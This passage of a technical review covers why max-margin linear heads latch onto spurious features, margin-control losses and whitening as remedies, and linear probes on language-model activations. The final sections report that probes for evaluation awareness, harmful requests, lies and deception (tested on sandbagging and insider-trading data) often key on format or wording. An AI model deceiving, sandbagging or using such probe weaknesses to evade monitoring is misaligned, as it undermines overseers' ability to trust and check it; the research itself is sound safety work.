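A new minority example has a margin of $c - s$ plus Gaussian noise centered on zero, so if $s$ exceeds $c$, the head gets fewer than half of these examples right.

The proof depends on how much noise weights can raise the minority examples' margins with little effect on the majority's. Suppose the noise weights are a small multiple $\gamma$ of the sum of the $k$ minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. A minority example's own noise vector is part of the sum, so its margin rises by about $\gamma d$. A majority example's noise vector is unrelated to the sum, so its margin changes randomly by about $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. The gain is about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the side effect, or 10 times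 with 100 minority examples and 10,000 noise features.

A head that combines these noise weights with the spurious feature needs a squared norm of about $4k/d + 1/B^2$. The spurious feature gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of $-1$, so the noise weights must add 2 to each minority example's margin, which adds $2^2/d$ to the squared norm. Puli and colleagues show that any head with $c \ge s$ needs a squared norm of at least about $10k/d$ when $d$ is much larger than $k$. The head that relies on the spurious feature has a smaller norm, even though a core weight of 1 would separate the data by itself.

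A corollary extends the result to heads with fewer features than examples, but its constants make it very weak. The proof sets $C_1$ at about 5.6 million, so even with a single minority example, the corollary requires about 110 million training examples.

### How many noise features it takes

The data are Gaussian, so one can calculate the max-margin head for realistic sizes instead of relying on the theorem. Suppose that the noise weights have length $r$. By a standard approximation for large Gaussian datasets, some choice of noise weights gives all 900 majority and 100 minority examples a margin of at least 1 when

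$$900\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-c-s+rg)_+^2\bigr] + 100\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-c+s+rg)_+^2\bigr] \;\le\; (d-2)\,r^2.$$

Here $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the subscript means negative values count as zero. The left side measures how far the examples fall short, and the right side measures how much shortfall the noise weights can make up. The max-margin head minimizes $c^2 + s^2/B^2 + r^2$ subject to this condition. The table gives the results for $B = 10$.

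| Features $d$ | Core contribution $c$ | Spurious contribution $s$ | Accuracy on new minority examples | Test accuracy (90% minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 85% | 87% |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 46% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 33% | 40% |

The spurious feature overtakes the core feature at about 760 features. Puli and colleagues are therefore right that a max-margin head can fail with fewer features than examples, and this failure occurs at far smaller sizes than their proof covers. But with 300 features, the max-margin head should classify nearly every test example correctly. The head in their simulation classified fewer than 40% correctly, so it was probably not close to the max-margin solution.

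Two of their other runs support this. With 200 features, ordinary training gave 100% test accuracy, although the head still put some weight on the spurious feature. By the formula above, the spurious feature and the noise can separate the training set without the core feature once there are about 256 noise coordinates. The head therefore has to use the core feature when there are 198 noise coordinates, but can drive the loss to zero without it when there are 298. In the second case, an optimizer that picks up the large spurious feature first can then use noise to separate the remaining training examples, and may take very long to reach the shortest separator.

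The other run had 800 features and a tiny L2 penalty of $10^{-8}$. Its test accuracy was about 50%, close to the 51% in the table. Unpenalized training did worse, although in theory it approaches the same head. The optimizer may be part of the reason. Puli and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the penalized run, and Soudry and colleagues had found that Adam was at a different separator after two million passes.

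Larger penalties lowered test accuracy below that of unpenalized training. With $B = 10$, a spurious weight of 0.1 adds as much to a margin as a core weight of 1, so a tight limit on the norm favors the spurious feature.

### Forcing the margins to be equal

A head that uses only the core feature gives every training example the same margin. A head that also uses the spurious feature gives majority examples a margin $2s$ larger than minority examples, unless noise offsets the difference. Puli and colleagues therefore proposed looking for heads with equal margins instead of maximizing the smallest margin.

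Their Theorem 2 covers the same data with fewer features than examples. If a head gives every training example the same positive margin $b$, then with probability one its core weight is $b$ and all its other weights are zero. The core feature adds the same amount to every margin, so the spurious feature and the noise must together add a constant as well. This gives one equation per example, and with random noise and more equations than weights, the only solution is to set those weights to zero. The argument needs at least one minority example, because if the spurious feature always agreed with the label, it too would add a constant, and any mixture of the two features whose contributions add up to $b$ would give equal margins.

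The logistic loss never stops rewarding a larger margin. Puli and colleagues propose several losses, which they call margin control, that start to rise again once the margin passes a threshold. One of them divides the margin $m$ by a factor that grows with it:

$$\log\Bigl(1 + e^{-m/(1+e^{m/T})}\Bigr).$$

The loss is lowest at a margin of $1.278\,T$, where the user sets the constant $T$. With $T = 1$, the loss is 0.69 at margin 0 (the decision boundary), 0.56 at margin 1.28 and 0.68 at margin 5. Because the loss rises beyond the minimum, gradient descent shrinks larger margins.

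Another loss in this family, spectral decoupling, is older. Pezeshki and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Starvation*, where a penalty on the squared outputs replaces the usual penalty on the weights:

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{-m}\bigr) + \lambda\,m^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the lowest loss is at a margin of about 1.2. The spectral decoupling penalty was meant to stop a strong feature from slowing the learning of a weaker one. Puli and colleagues point out that the theory behind it doesn't cover their data, because it assumes that training examples are nearly orthogonal. In their data, two examples with the same label and the same spurious attribute have a dot product of 101 plus noise. Spectral decoupling still works on these data because it pulls the margins toward the same value.

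In the simulation with 300 features, all the margin-control losses brought test accuracy to nearly 100%, three of them within 5,000 passes. They did the same for a small neural network trained on 3,000 examples with 100 features, where test accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 passes of ordinary training.

For the benchmarks, Puli and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, so the encoders were not frozen. They compared margin control with ordinary ERM and with Just Train Twice, which trains one model and then a second with extra weight on the first one's errors. The table shows worst-group accuracy. They chose settings and decided when to stop training on the basis of the validation set, using its group labels for the first three columns and only its class labels for the last three.

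| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, no group labels | CivilComments, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 75.2% | 69.9% | 71.7% | 53.3% | 53.4% |
| Loss with damped margin | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

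Margin control helps most when group labels are unavailable. The gains are averages over only two runs, and the ERM result on CelebA varied by 9.4 points between runs. That result also depended heavily on the learning rate and weight penalty. It exceeded 60% at only two of eight combinations, while every margin-control loss stayed above 70% at all eight. Puli and colleagues used group labels to tune their losses' extra constants at each combination, which favors those losses in the comparison. They suspect that a large learning rate and heavy penalty help ERM by keeping margins from growing.

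Theorem 2 doesn't explain these results. The networks have far more parameters than examples, so they could reach equal margins by memorizing the minority. More than 75% of the examples in each dataset belong to one class. A single target margin could bias a network toward that class, so the losses also needed different constants for each class. CelebA also breaks the assumption of a perfect core feature, because many of its hair-color labels are wrong. A network trained on 5,000 images split equally among the four groups reached only 89% accuracy on the worst group, and many of its errors were on mislabeled images.

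### The max-margin problem in whitened coordinates

Holstege and colleagues reach nearly the same objective from the geometry of the features. Whitening gives the features unit variance in every direction. It requires no new loss and can be applied to any frozen features before fitting the head.

Center the features and write their covariance matrix as $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$. The columns $u_k$ of $U$ are uncorrelated directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the data along $u_k$. For each direction with nonzero variance, define a whitened coordinate and a matching weight,

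$$z_k = \frac{u_k \cdot x}{\sqrt{\lambda_k}}, \qquad v_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\;(u_k \cdot w).$$

The square roots cancel, so the score $w \cdot x$ equals $v \cdot z$ for every training example, and the margin constraints stay the same. The norm does change:

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k (u_k \cdot w)^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

Directions with zero variance add nothing to any training score, so the shortest head gives them no weight. The max-margin problem is therefore

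$$\min_v \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(v \cdot z_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i.$$

Every $z_k$ has a variance of 1, so a head with equal weights $v_k$ uses the directions equally. But a weight of 1 adds 0.04 to the objective the max-margin head minimizes when the direction has variance 25, and 1 when it has variance 1. The head therefore favors high-variance directions, and the strength of this preference depends only on the ratio of the variances. An L2 penalty of any size contains the same sum, so a head trained with one has the same preference even if it never gets near the max-margin limit.

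Whitening replaces this sum with $\sum_k v_k^2$. In the original coordinates that is

$$\sum_k v_k^2 = w^\top \Sigma\, w = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i)^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i m_i^2,$$

because the data are centered and squaring removes the label. A max-margin head on whitened features thus minimizes the mean squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. Margins larger than 1 are now costly, and a head that gives every example a margin of exactly 1 can't be beaten. This is the link to Puli and colleagues. On their data, with fewer features than examples, the core-only head reaches that minimum, and by their Theorem 2 no other head does. Holstege and colleagues conclude that the whitened max-margin head has a core weight of 1 and no other weights.

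The same identity connects whitening to spectral decoupling. For a linear head on centered features, the penalty on squared outputs equals a constant times $\sum_k v_k^2$, which is an ordinary L2 penalty in whitened coordinates, so logistic regression with spectral decoupling is the same problem as L2-penalized logistic regression on whitened features. The equivalence does not hold for the version Puli and colleagues used, which pulls the outputs of each class toward a chosen target instead of toward zero.

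Standardization, which scales each feature to unit variance separately, is weaker than whitening because it leaves the features correlated. Some combinations of features therefore still vary much more than others. If a background shifts 200 features together, those features still combine into one direction of very high variance after standardization.

### The whitened head when features outnumber examples

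With more features than examples, many heads can give every training example a margin of exactly 1, and Theorem 2 no longer distinguishes among them. Holstege and colleagues analyze this case for the kind of data that Bayat and colleagues used. The core feature is the label plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the spurious feature is the attribute plus noise of the same variance, multiplied by $\gamma$. The data also have $q$ pure noise coordinates, and $n$ and $q$ grow together with $q/n$ fixed at $\psi > 1$.

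Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the attribute and the label, which is 0.8 when they agree on 90% of examples, and write $\zeta = 1 + \sigma^2$. The weights of the whitened head converge to

$$w_{\text{core}} \to \frac{\zeta - \rho^2}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} \to \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\gamma\,(\zeta^2 - \rho^2)}.$$

For $\rho = 0.8$, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 5$, the core weight is $0.37/0.3801 \approx 0.97$ and the spurious weight is $0.008/1.9005 \approx 0.004$. The spurious feature has size 5, so it contributes about 0.02 to a score. Doubling $\gamma$ halves the weight and leaves the contribution unchanged, so the scale of the spurious feature no longer matters.

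These limits are the weights that least-squares regression with unlimited data would give the two features if there were no noise coordinates. They match because whitening before logistic regression in effect turns it into linear regression. The proof shows that when there are more features than examples and the classes are balanced, the whitened max-margin head equals the shortest head that predicts every label exactly by linear regression on the original features.

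The formulas also show when whitening stops helping. The table gives the two features' contributions to a majority example's margin at different rates of agreement.

| Agreement in training | Core, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | Spurious, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | Core, $\sigma^2 = 1$ | Spurious, $\sigma^2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
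| 100% (limit) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the core and spurious features always agree in the training data, only scale distinguishes them, and whitening removes the difference in scale. The head then weights them equally, so a new example whose features disagree gets a score near zero. This is still better than without whitening, where a spurious feature five times as large as the core feature contributes 25 times as much to the score. Without noise, whitening changes nothing, because the data $x = (ay, by)$ vary only along the direction $(a, b)$, and a head on the single whitened coordinate maps back to that direction.

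Whitening also fails when the core feature is noisy. The proof extends to features with different noise levels, so in the earlier example with a noisy core feature and a noiseless spurious one, the whitened head converges to the same least-squares weights, 0.16 and 0.76, and misclassifies most new minority examples.

### Near-equal numbers of features and examples

Whitening divides the data along each principal direction by its standard deviation, so it amplifies the directions in which the data hardly vary. When there are about as many features as examples, the smallest eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are close to zero by chance, and whitening amplifies directions that contain only noise.

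The theorem gives the size of the damage. On a new example, the noise weights add a random amount to the score with variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\psi - 1}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\sigma^2(\zeta - \rho^2)}{\zeta^2 - \rho^2}.$$

In the example with a core weight of 0.97, $\tau^2$ is about 0.0097. With twice as many noise features as examples, the random part has a standard deviation of 0.1, too small to matter against an average minority margin of 0.95. With 1.01 times as many, the standard deviation is about 1, and the head misclassifies roughly 17% of new minority examples. With 1.001 times as many, it misclassifies 38%.

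In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, Holstege and colleagues found the same collapse when the number of features equaled the number of examples, but good accuracy when there were fewer or more features. Their remedy is a shrinkage estimator, which corrects each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for the error caused by having too few examples. With it, whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it still did much better than no preprocessing when there were more. On the real benchmarks, shrinkage made no significant difference. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 outputs, so the collapse would be a concern for a head trained on around 2,000 images, but none of the full training sets is that small.

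### Tests on fine-tuned encoders

For the benchmark tests, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. They then froze each encoder and fitted a new logistic regression head with an L2 penalty on the features of the same training data. They chose the penalty strength from 24 values by class-balanced validation accuracy, without group labels. They ran every fit until it converged, so unfinished training can't explain their results, whereas it might explain those of the simulation by Puli and colleagues.

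On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with unprocessed features and by 23.6 points compared with standardized ones, so standardization lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also improved worst-group accuracy significantly on CelebA. On both image datasets it raised the average accuracy over the four groups too, so the minority groups gained more than the majority groups lost, if they lost anything. On MultiNLI the change was not significant.

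To test the predicted mechanism, they measured each head's Rayleigh quotient, the variance of the data along the direction of its weights. In the simulated data with $\gamma = 5$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, a head that used only the spurious feature would have a quotient of 25.25, compared with 1.01 for a head that used only the core feature. On all three benchmarks, the quotient was highest for heads on unprocessed features, lower after standardization and much lower after whitening. The eigenvalue derivation predicts this order.

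Holstege and colleagues got similar results with two newer encoders, DINO (an image encoder pretrained without labels) and DeBERTa (a successor to BERT). The one exception was CelebA, where standardization did as well as whitening on the DINO features. They fine-tuned these encoders on the biased data, as they had the earlier ones. Fine-tuning on photographs in which the background nearly always matches the bird may increase the variance along the background direction, so the 13.5 points might not carry over to an encoder that has never seen the biased data.

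They also added whitening to three methods that already retrain the last layer:

- Deep feature reweighting, which fits the head on held-out data with equal groups, improved on Waterbirds.
- Automatic feature reweighting, which gives held-out examples more weight the less confident the original network was in the right answer, also improved on Waterbirds.
- NeuronTune, which removes features that take large values on misclassified examples, did not improve over unprocessed features on any benchmark, and it lost 0.8 points on MultiNLI.

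The other changes in worst-group accuracy over unprocessed features were not significant. The heads from these methods mostly had low Rayleigh quotients before whitening, which left less for whitening to improve. Deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds was the exception, and it gained the most. The small size of the balanced samples may have contributed to that gain. In this version of Waterbirds, the validation set has the same imbalance as the training set and its smallest group has 13 images, so each balanced sample had at most 52 images for 2,048 features. The group-balanced heads of Kirichenko and colleagues were trained on about ten times as many images.

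### When the high-variance directions are the useful ones

Whitening helps only if the spurious feature lies along directions of high variance and the core feature does not. Holstege and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their method. They add that whitening doesn't address other causes of failure, such as the geometric skew described by Nagarajan and colleagues.

Earlier work had already found that whitening can hurt, in experiments without any spurious feature. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove that many models trained by gradient descent, including linear heads and networks whose first layer is fully connected, make predictions that depend on the inputs only through the dot products between examples. These dot products measure how similar the examples are. With at least as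 many features as training examples, whitening makes all the training examples orthogonal and equally long, so the model can't learn from the similarities among them. It can still use the similarity between a new example and each training example. Computing the whitening from the training and test data together removes that information too if there are fewer examples in total than features, and accuracy falls to chance.

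One of their experiments resembles training a linear head on frozen features. They passed CIFAR-10 photographs through a convolutional network with random weights and fitted a linear model on its 512 outputs. Whitening the outputs made training faster, but the best test accuracy was always lower than without whitening. With fully connected networks trained directly on the photographs, the gap was still 20 points at the largest dataset size.

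Wadia and colleagues' explanation for the harm from whitening is that, under the squared loss, gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. If the signal lies in those directions and the noise in the others, a model that stops training early has learned the signal and little of the noise. After whitening, it learns both at the same speed. They expect the harm to be minimal when examples far outnumber features, to grow as the number of examples falls toward the number of features, and to be most severe when there are no more examples than features. MultiNLI, with 206,175 examples for BERT's 768 features, is safe by this standard. Waterbirds, with 4,795 images for 2,048 features, is less clearly safe, yet whitening raised accuracy there.

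The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. Wadia and colleagues measured accuracy on test data like the training data, where even spurious features are useful if they predict the label. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, evening out the variance of the background pixels likewise reduced reliance on the background and raised the test loss on ordinary images. A practitioner who chooses between whitened and unwhitened features by average validation accuracy may therefore pick the head that relies on the background.

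Wadia and colleagues also tested second-order optimizers, which rescale each gradient step by the curvature of the loss and act much like whitening. Without regularization, these optimizers generalized worse than gradient descent. A regularized version that rescales only the steepest directions trained faster and, at intermediate strengths, had a lower test loss than gradient descent. Holstege and colleagues use shrinkage only to correct errors in the estimated eigenvalues, and otherwise aim for full whitening. Nobody seems to have tested partial whitening on a spurious-correlation benchmark.

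Dragutinović and colleagues found another benefit of learning strong directions first. They trained a linear network to translate four symbols from any of seven input formats into any of seven output formats, but training covered only two output formats for each input format. All translations passed through one shared layer, which was large enough to memorize the training pairs. Stochastic gradient descent learned the common structure and translated correctly between formats that were never paired in training. A simplified version of Muon, which learns all directions at the same speed, fitted the training pairs just as well but failed on the new ones. The experiment trained every layer of the networks, so the result applies to whitening frozen features only by analogy.

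A penalty on the spurious direction can also remove useful information. *BiasFlow* compares three penalties for training a ResNet-18 on CelebA, each combined with five training methods. With a penalty that reduces the share of total variance along the estimated spurious direction, worst-group accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 46.7%, compared with 61.1% to 82.8% for a penalty that removes differences between the groups within each class. The variance penalty lowered the measured bias more than the others, but it also suppressed information about hair color that lay along the same direction. Each figure comes from a single run. The variance penalty shrinks one direction in the encoder itself, whereas whitening rescales every direction and, with enough examples, keeps the information available to the head.

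## Probes on language-model activations (2023 to 2026)

Probes on language models are closer to the case the theories describe than most of the benchmark tests are, because researchers don't first fine-tune the encoder on the biased data. At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a linear classifier that researchers fit to these frozen features on a set of labeled texts, to separate, say, true statements from false ones. But the two classes of text usually differ in more than the property of interest, and the probe may rely on topic, format or wording instead.

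### A truth direction and a feature that overlaps with it

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to the activations of three sizes of LLaMA-2 on simple statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", to find the direction along which the model represents truth. They argued that logistic regression can miss this direction even without a spurious correlation. This can happen when a second feature varies independently of truth and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the max-margin solution, which tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the second feature.

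Suppose that truth lies along $(1, 0)$ and the second feature along $(0.6,\, 0.8)$. Both take the values $+1$ and $-1$, independently of each other. Multiplying by the label gives two kinds of example, $(1.6,\, 0.8)$ and $(0.4,\, -0.8)$, so the constraints are

$$1.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,w_2 \ge 1, \qquad 0.4\,w_1 - 0.8\,w_2 \ge 1.$$

Both hold with equality at the solution, $w = (1,\, -0.75)$, which is perpendicular to the second feature and 37 degrees from the truth direction.

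Marks and Tegmark's alternative, the mass-mean probe, uses the difference between the average activations of the true and false statements. In this example the second feature averages out, so the difference is $(2, 0)$, exactly the truth direction. This direction also separates the data, with margins in the ratio 0.4 to 1.6.

The tilt helps when the only goal is to classify data like the training data. If the second feature were twice as large, the mass-mean probe would misclassify half the statements and the max-margin probe would misclassify none. To classify data like the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply the mean difference by the inverse within-class covariance, which amounts to whitening the data first. They prove that for Gaussian classes with equal covariance and unlimited data, the result is the logistic regression direction. The tilt does harm when new data contain a feature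 along the second coordinate that was absent in training, because the max-margin probe responds to it and the mass-mean probe does not.

On the two larger models, both kinds of probe classified statements from new datasets about equally well, but they differed more in an intervention experiment. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of a false statement and checked whether the model then called the statement true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it is for true statements, mass-mean probes trained on statements about cities scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model, against 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression had the larger effect when they tried to make the model call true statements false. Marks and Tegmark illustrated the tilt with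 hypothetical data and did not measure it in the models, so it remains a possible explanation for the gap in the 13-billion-parameter model.

Later comparisons don't favor the mass-mean probe for detection. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that logistic regression did better on new datasets from familiar tasks, while the mass-mean probe did slightly better on unfamiliar tasks, averaging 70.5% accuracy against 69.2%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on five types of truth and chose logistic regression for its performance across types. The angle between two probes also poorly predicts whether one will work on the other's data. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) found that the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% of the variation in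 transfer. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the new data explained at least 93%, because it gives little weight to directions in which those data hardly vary.

### Truth and plausibility

True statements are usually also plausible. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the probability the model assigned to a statement about a city correlated with its truth at 0.85. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to $-0.63$, since the model's most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France". Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements together with their negations did better on new datasets, as one would expect if the negations broke the link between truth and features like plausibility.

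The size of the problem depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements without "not" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 means the ranking is backwards. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers worked on negated statements.

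### Contests between perfectly confounded features

A 2026 study of feature strength tested which of two features a classifier uses when either one would separate the training data. The researchers chose 37 features that a text either has or lacks, including language, code, emotional tone, lying and a single planted word. They could build passages with all four combinations of presence and absence for 663 pairs of features. For language and code, for example, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. They also trained a classifier on each pair in the opposite orientation (here, English code against Spanish prose), which gave 1,326 contests in total.

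Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. One classifier was a linear probe on the model's frozen activations, averaged over all tokens in the passage. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the whole model to classify the same passages. They measured the outcome of a contest as the log-odds in favor of one feature, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. Log-odds are in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

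They then gave each feature $A$ a single number, its strength $s_A$, so that the outcome of a contest is approximately

$$s_A - s_B.$$

Chess ratings work in the same way. To test the formula, they refitted the strengths without one pair and predicted that pair's winner.

| Result | Linear probe | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Winner predicted correctly for the pair left out | 96.5% | 92.4% |
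| If A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Rank correlation of strengths with other language models | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Average shift when the losing feature is made more extreme | 0.22 nats | 3.7 nats |

For probes, strength closely tracked how far a feature moves the average activation. A short derivation shows why. Let $d_A$ be the difference between the average activations for the two values of feature $A$, and $d_B$ the same for $B$, and suppose that their effects add. The means of the two training classes then lie at $\pm(d_A + d_B)/2$ around a midpoint. The study's logistic probe had a strong penalty, so it points approximately along the difference between these means, $d_A + d_B$. Test passages with the first value of $A$ and the second value of $B$ average $(d_A - d_B)/2$ from the midpoint, and their score is

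$$(d_A + d_B)\cdot\frac{d_A - d_B}{2} = \frac{\|d_A\|^2 - \|d_B\|^2}{2}.$$

The feature that moves the activations further determines the prediction, and each feature's strength is half its squared length. The margin in the two-feature max-margin example has the same numerator, $a^2 - b^2$. Neither the angle between the features nor the orientation of the training data affects which feature determines the prediction, since replacing $d_B$ with $-d_B$ changes nothing. Consistent with this, the probes almost never changed their preferred feature when the researchers reversed the pairing.

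This agreement supports the role of scale, but it doesn't test the max-margin limit. A strong penalty gives the difference of class means, which approaches the max-margin head only as the penalty vanishes. The two are the same when every example of a class has the same features, but they may differ on real passages.

The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest. If every lie in a training set is also written in an emotional tone, a probe trained on it will therefore tend to detect the tone. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference ranked near the bottom at every layer, although harmfulness rose somewhat in the middle layers. Making the weaker feature more extreme, for example by making every sentence in a passage false, reversed the result in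 only one of 663 probe contests.

The fine-tuned models' ranking of the features had a correlation of only 0.63 with the probes' ranking. The fine-tuned models relied heavily on some planted strings that hardly moved the average activation. Naming the intended feature in the prompt moved most of them toward it but left the probes almost unchanged. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

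The researchers rate the study's rigor slightly below that of an interim update in a research training program. People designed the experiments, but AI systems ran them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but that there is around an 80% chance that the overall story is right. They worry most about the passages, which language models both wrote and labeled. The ranking also held up less well when they trained on six correlated features at once instead of two.

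### Perfect confounding and partial correlation

In these contests the two features agree on every training example, whereas the memorization theory and both skews concern training sets in which the features disagree on a minority of examples. Under perfect confounding, there are no minority examples to reweight or to keep when subsampling, and nothing in the training data makes one feature core and the other spurious. The study therefore bears on the part of the theory about scale, and only indirectly on the rest.

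The distinction also changes how probe types compare. Suppose a core feature has size 1 and a spurious feature has size 3. When the two always agree, the max-margin head and the mass-mean probe both point along $(1, 3)$. If the spurious feature instead disagrees with the label in 5% of each class, the max-margin head gives it no weight on these clean features. The mass-mean probe points along $(1,\, 2.7)$, because the average spurious value in each class falls by only a tenth. It still misclassifies every minority example, and would do so until the minority made up more than 44% of the data. The mass-mean probe removes a feature that is independent of the label, as in the example of Marks and Tegmark, but keeps one that is correlated with it. The max-margin head's advantage can disappear in real activations, which often have enough dimensions for the head to memorize the minority examples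 instead of ignoring the spurious feature.

The feature-strength experiments also included counterexamples that broke the perfect correlation. For both probes and fine-tuned models, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples rather than their share of the data. This is hard to reconcile with the derivation for probes, since the difference between class means depends only on the share. It fits the memorization model better, where the norm a head needs to memorize the minority examples depends on how many there are.

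In another test, they trained on three of the four kinds of passage, labeled by the weaker, intended feature, and tested on the fourth. The classifier followed the intended feature in 69% of cases. It usually failed when the other feature was stronger by more than about 12.7 nats, and most failures involved behaviors such as lying. A max-margin head on two clean features would succeed no matter how large the gap was. A probe along the difference of class means, with its boundary halfway between them, would fail once the stronger feature was about 15% larger than the intended one. The results lie between these two predictions.

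### Probes that learned the format

Perfect confounding is common in practice because researchers often collect each class from a separate source. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested or used. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, so the format of the text always matches the type of situation. Devbunova fitted logistic regression to frozen activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,076 length-matched prompts per class. She then had another model rewrite the user requests as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options.

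| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format always agrees with situation | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds of prompt | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that the probe classified as a test. The first probe classified by format on both kinds of prompt where format and situation disagreed. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was sensitive to the template, not the style. A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, largely avoided the problem. But its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognize the sources, including the rewriting model's wording, and might fail on prompts from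 a fifth source.

Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines, which maximize the margin while tolerating some violations, on the frozen activations of seven language models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets. One probe, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 99.5% on these prompts but detected only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in one new dataset and 41.7% in another. When asked directly, the language model itself correctly classified at least 99.5% of the prompts in each new dataset.

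To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For one set of harmful prompts, the Llama probe's accuracy fell from 99.5% on the originals to 20.6% on the harmless versions, about four in five of which it still flagged. When they also rephrased the harmless prompts to change their structure, accuracy rose to 96.0%. Vocabulary mattered too. Benign questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, produced false alarms 40% to 80% of the time. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

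### Deception probes and directions that transfer

High variance does not reliably identify the spurious directions in activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on frozen activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from role-playing scenarios. The probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then restricted the probe to a few principal components of the training activations, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. They chose the components with labeled examples from the new dataset but still fitted the weights on the role-playing data. With 13 or 14 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, so the activations contained directions that transfer. The same number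 of highest-variance components did far worse, as did the components the original probe weighted most.

The same problem affects probes for truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes three tests in which the false answer, rather than the true one, has a property that usually accompanies truth. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes the false answer. In the third, the false answer obeys a formatting instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "(13)" or "[11]". In a fourth test, true and false answers follow the same instruction to play a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

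| What the probe learned from | Probability | Character's belief | Instruction | Same character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements and their negations | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
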